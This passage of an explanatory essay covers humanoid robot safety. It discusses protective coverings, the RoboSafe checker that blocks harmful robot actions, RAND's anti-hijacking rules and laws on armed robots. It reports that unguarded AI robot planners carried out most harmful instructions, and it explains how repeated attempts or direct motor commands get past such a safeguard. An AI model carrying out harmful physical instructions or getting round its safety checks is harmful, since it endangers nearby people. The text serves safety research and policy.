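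or about 4,100 newtons if a 12-millimetre pad does all the work. If a person's chest gives way by 3 centimetres, the pad raises the stopping distance from 3 centimetres to at most 4.2, which lowers the average force by about 29%. The covering should therefore help a person much less than the 87% suggests.

The covering also spreads the force over a larger area, which matters for cuts and fractures. In a more realistic test, the robot's arm struck a punching bag, and the covering reduced the highest pressure by 59%, from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. That is good evidence that the covering makes a blow less damaging, though a punching bag can't show whether the blow would break ribs. Nobody tested a robot falling on a crash-test dummy, and a 42-kilogram humanoid falls with about six times the energy of the dropped weight.

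The covering protects the robot even more clearly than it protects people. The robot broke after one or two hard falls without the covering, but with it got through more than 30 in a row without visible damage, and survived a tumble down a long staircase and a 3-metre drop. Both kinds of protection are useful in accidents. If a hijacked robot were chasing someone, though, the covering would reduce its physical force but improve its continuation, meaning its ability to keep going.

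Wang and colleagues, some of whom work for the robot maker EngineAI, haven't yet measured how the material ages or how heat and damp affect it. The material also doesn't protect people from a hard object in the robot's hand, and an owner could take it off.

### Software that checks each action

Many harmful actions need very little force, so torque caps and padding can't prevent them. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the roboticist George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. A safeguard has to account for the robot's surroundings as well as the command.

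*RoboSafe* (2025) describes software that tries to do this. One AI model plans the robot's actions, and a second checks each action before the robot carries it out. The second model analyzes the scene, retrieves similar dangerous cases and writes a short program to check for a hazard, such as a fork in the microwave. If the program finds one, the software blocks the action. The software also reviews recent steps and can add a missing one, such as turning off the stove.

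In a simulated home, three robot planners without safeguards carried out 84% of harmful instructions on average. With the RoboSafe safeguard they carried out 5%, while their success at harmless tasks fell from 96% to 89%. Another safeguard, ThinkSafe, let through 8% of the harmful instructions but cut success at harmless tasks to 24%, so low that most owners would turn it off.

RoboSafe did much worse when the danger came from the order of several steps. The planners produced a safe plan for these tasks 37% of the time, up from 10%.

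Five per cent is also less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.8% chance of getting through, 20 attempts would give a chance of

1 − 0.952²⁰ ≈ 0.63

that at least one did. Real attempts aren't independent, since a safeguard that recognises one version of a request will probably recognise similar ones, so this is a pessimistic estimate.

The physical test gave a small tabletop arm with a suction pump two tasks. In one, the arm picked up a knife and was about to swing it around. In the other, it was about to drop a wooden cube onto a figure lying below. RoboSafe stopped the arm both times, after it had picked up the object.

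This shows that the software can run on a real robot, but two successes are very weak evidence of reliability. A safeguard that worked only 22% of the time would pass both tests about one time in 20. The arm also had a fixed base, so it could stop safely in mid-action, which a humanoid on one leg can't. And the safeguard was tested against a harmful instruction, but a hijacker who can send commands straight to the motors would bypass it.

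### RAND's proposed restrictions

Vermeer and colleagues propose limits aimed at hijackers. Their list is a set of examples for governments to consider:

- Wired updates. A robot would accept new software only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. This would stop an attacker from changing a robot's software over the air while it works. It wouldn't stop a bad update that came through the charging station itself, so the company's own systems would still need protection.
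- Authorised wireless control. Robots would ignore all wireless signals except an encrypted channel to an approved human controller, who could steer a malfunctioning or hijacked robot away from danger.
- Keep-away signals. Transmitters around places such as oil refineries would tell robots to stay back. A similar transmitter could protect a school, but it works only if the hijacker can't make the robot ignore it.
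- Safe shutdown. A failing robot would first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then go somewhere safe to wait for repair. A ground robot in a crowd can often just stop, but a drone has to come down somewhere.
- Bans on some combinations. Governments might keep robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and onboard AGI out of some sensitive places.

Some of these proposals conflict. Remote shutdown needs a wireless link, and anyone who steals the credentials for that link could shut down or steer every robot that accepts them. Giving each robot its own credentials would limit the damage, but someone would have to manage millions of credentials and find the right one in an emergency.

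Jamming creates a related dilemma. If a robot keeps operating after it loses the link, an attacker can prevent a shutdown by jamming the signal, but if it stops, anyone with a jammer can disable every robot nearby, including one carrying a patient. A humanoid that loses the link could even fall over, as Agility's early controller shows. The least bad option is probably for the robot to finish or abandon its movement safely and then wait, which again requires a reliable onboard controller.

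The limits on computing and on communication conflict too. A robot without a powerful onboard computer needs a constant connection to an AI model elsewhere, which attackers could exploit. If a robot accepts almost no wireless signals, it has to run its AI onboard, which is the feature Vermeer and colleagues fear most. They suggest onboard AI that is good only at navigation and the robot's own tasks. That works for a lawnmower, but much less well for a household humanoid, whose tasks could be almost anything.

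*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most focus on physical safety, such as preventing collisions and falls, while fewer address cybersecurity or standards.

Vermeer and colleagues raise the main objections to their own list, the first of which is cost. Almost any ban gives up some economic benefit, and governments have to agree that the risk justifies the loss. Vermeer and colleagues therefore favour restrictions that depend on the setting, so that a specialised vacuum would need little regulation in a home but would be banned from a military command centre.

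Their other objection is that a ban would be hard to enforce. Malicious builders will ignore it, and honest companies may design robots that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. Inspection is also hard to scale because software can change the day after a robot is inspected. Spending two hours on each of the 510,000 humanoids that IDC expects companies to ship in 2030 would take about 600 full-time inspectors, which is affordable, but repeating the work after monthly updates would take about 7,200 inspectors. Inspectors could check a sample of each model instead, but they would miss changes that owners or hijackers make to individual robots.

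### Rules on armed robots

Weapons are the clearest case for leaving an ability out, because few civilian jobs need an armed robot. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility, Unitree and three other companies signed an open letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. They pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so, and to review customers' plans where possible. They did not object to technology governments already used for defence and policing.

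The pledge is useful because these companies make some of the most capable legged robots. But breaking it carries no legal penalty, and a company has little control over a robot once someone has bought or resold it.

Laws adopted since then cover only parts of the problem. Illinois banned police from arming drones in 2023, but that law doesn't apply to armies or private owners. San Francisco's supervisors voted in late 2022 to let police use robots for deadly force in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. A Massachusetts bill that Boston Dynamics supported in 2023 proposed a broader ban on making, selling and using armed robots, with exceptions for the military. Vermeer and colleagues likewise want to ban armed, AGI-enabled general-purpose robots from all civilian uses, but not from military ones.

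International rules would have to deal with the military exception. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The agreement doesn't yet restrict any weapon. Experts have two years to produce a text, and the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. Both the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

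The text will bind careful makers more than hostile ones, whatever it requires. A company that wants to sell robots in many countries has a reputation to protect, products that inspectors can buy and assets that courts can seize. An armed group has none of these, and an army that wants autonomous weapons can order them without a speed cap or a shutdown link. Software safeguards also bind careful makers more, because someone building a robot to hurt people would not install them.

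Hijackers, by contrast, have to use robots that other people chose and bought. If household robots have gears too slow for a chase and hands too weak to turn a stiff door handle, an attacker who takes over 7,000 of them is bound by the same limits. Hardware limits therefore protect most against hijacking and accidents, and almost not at all against a purpose-built weapon.
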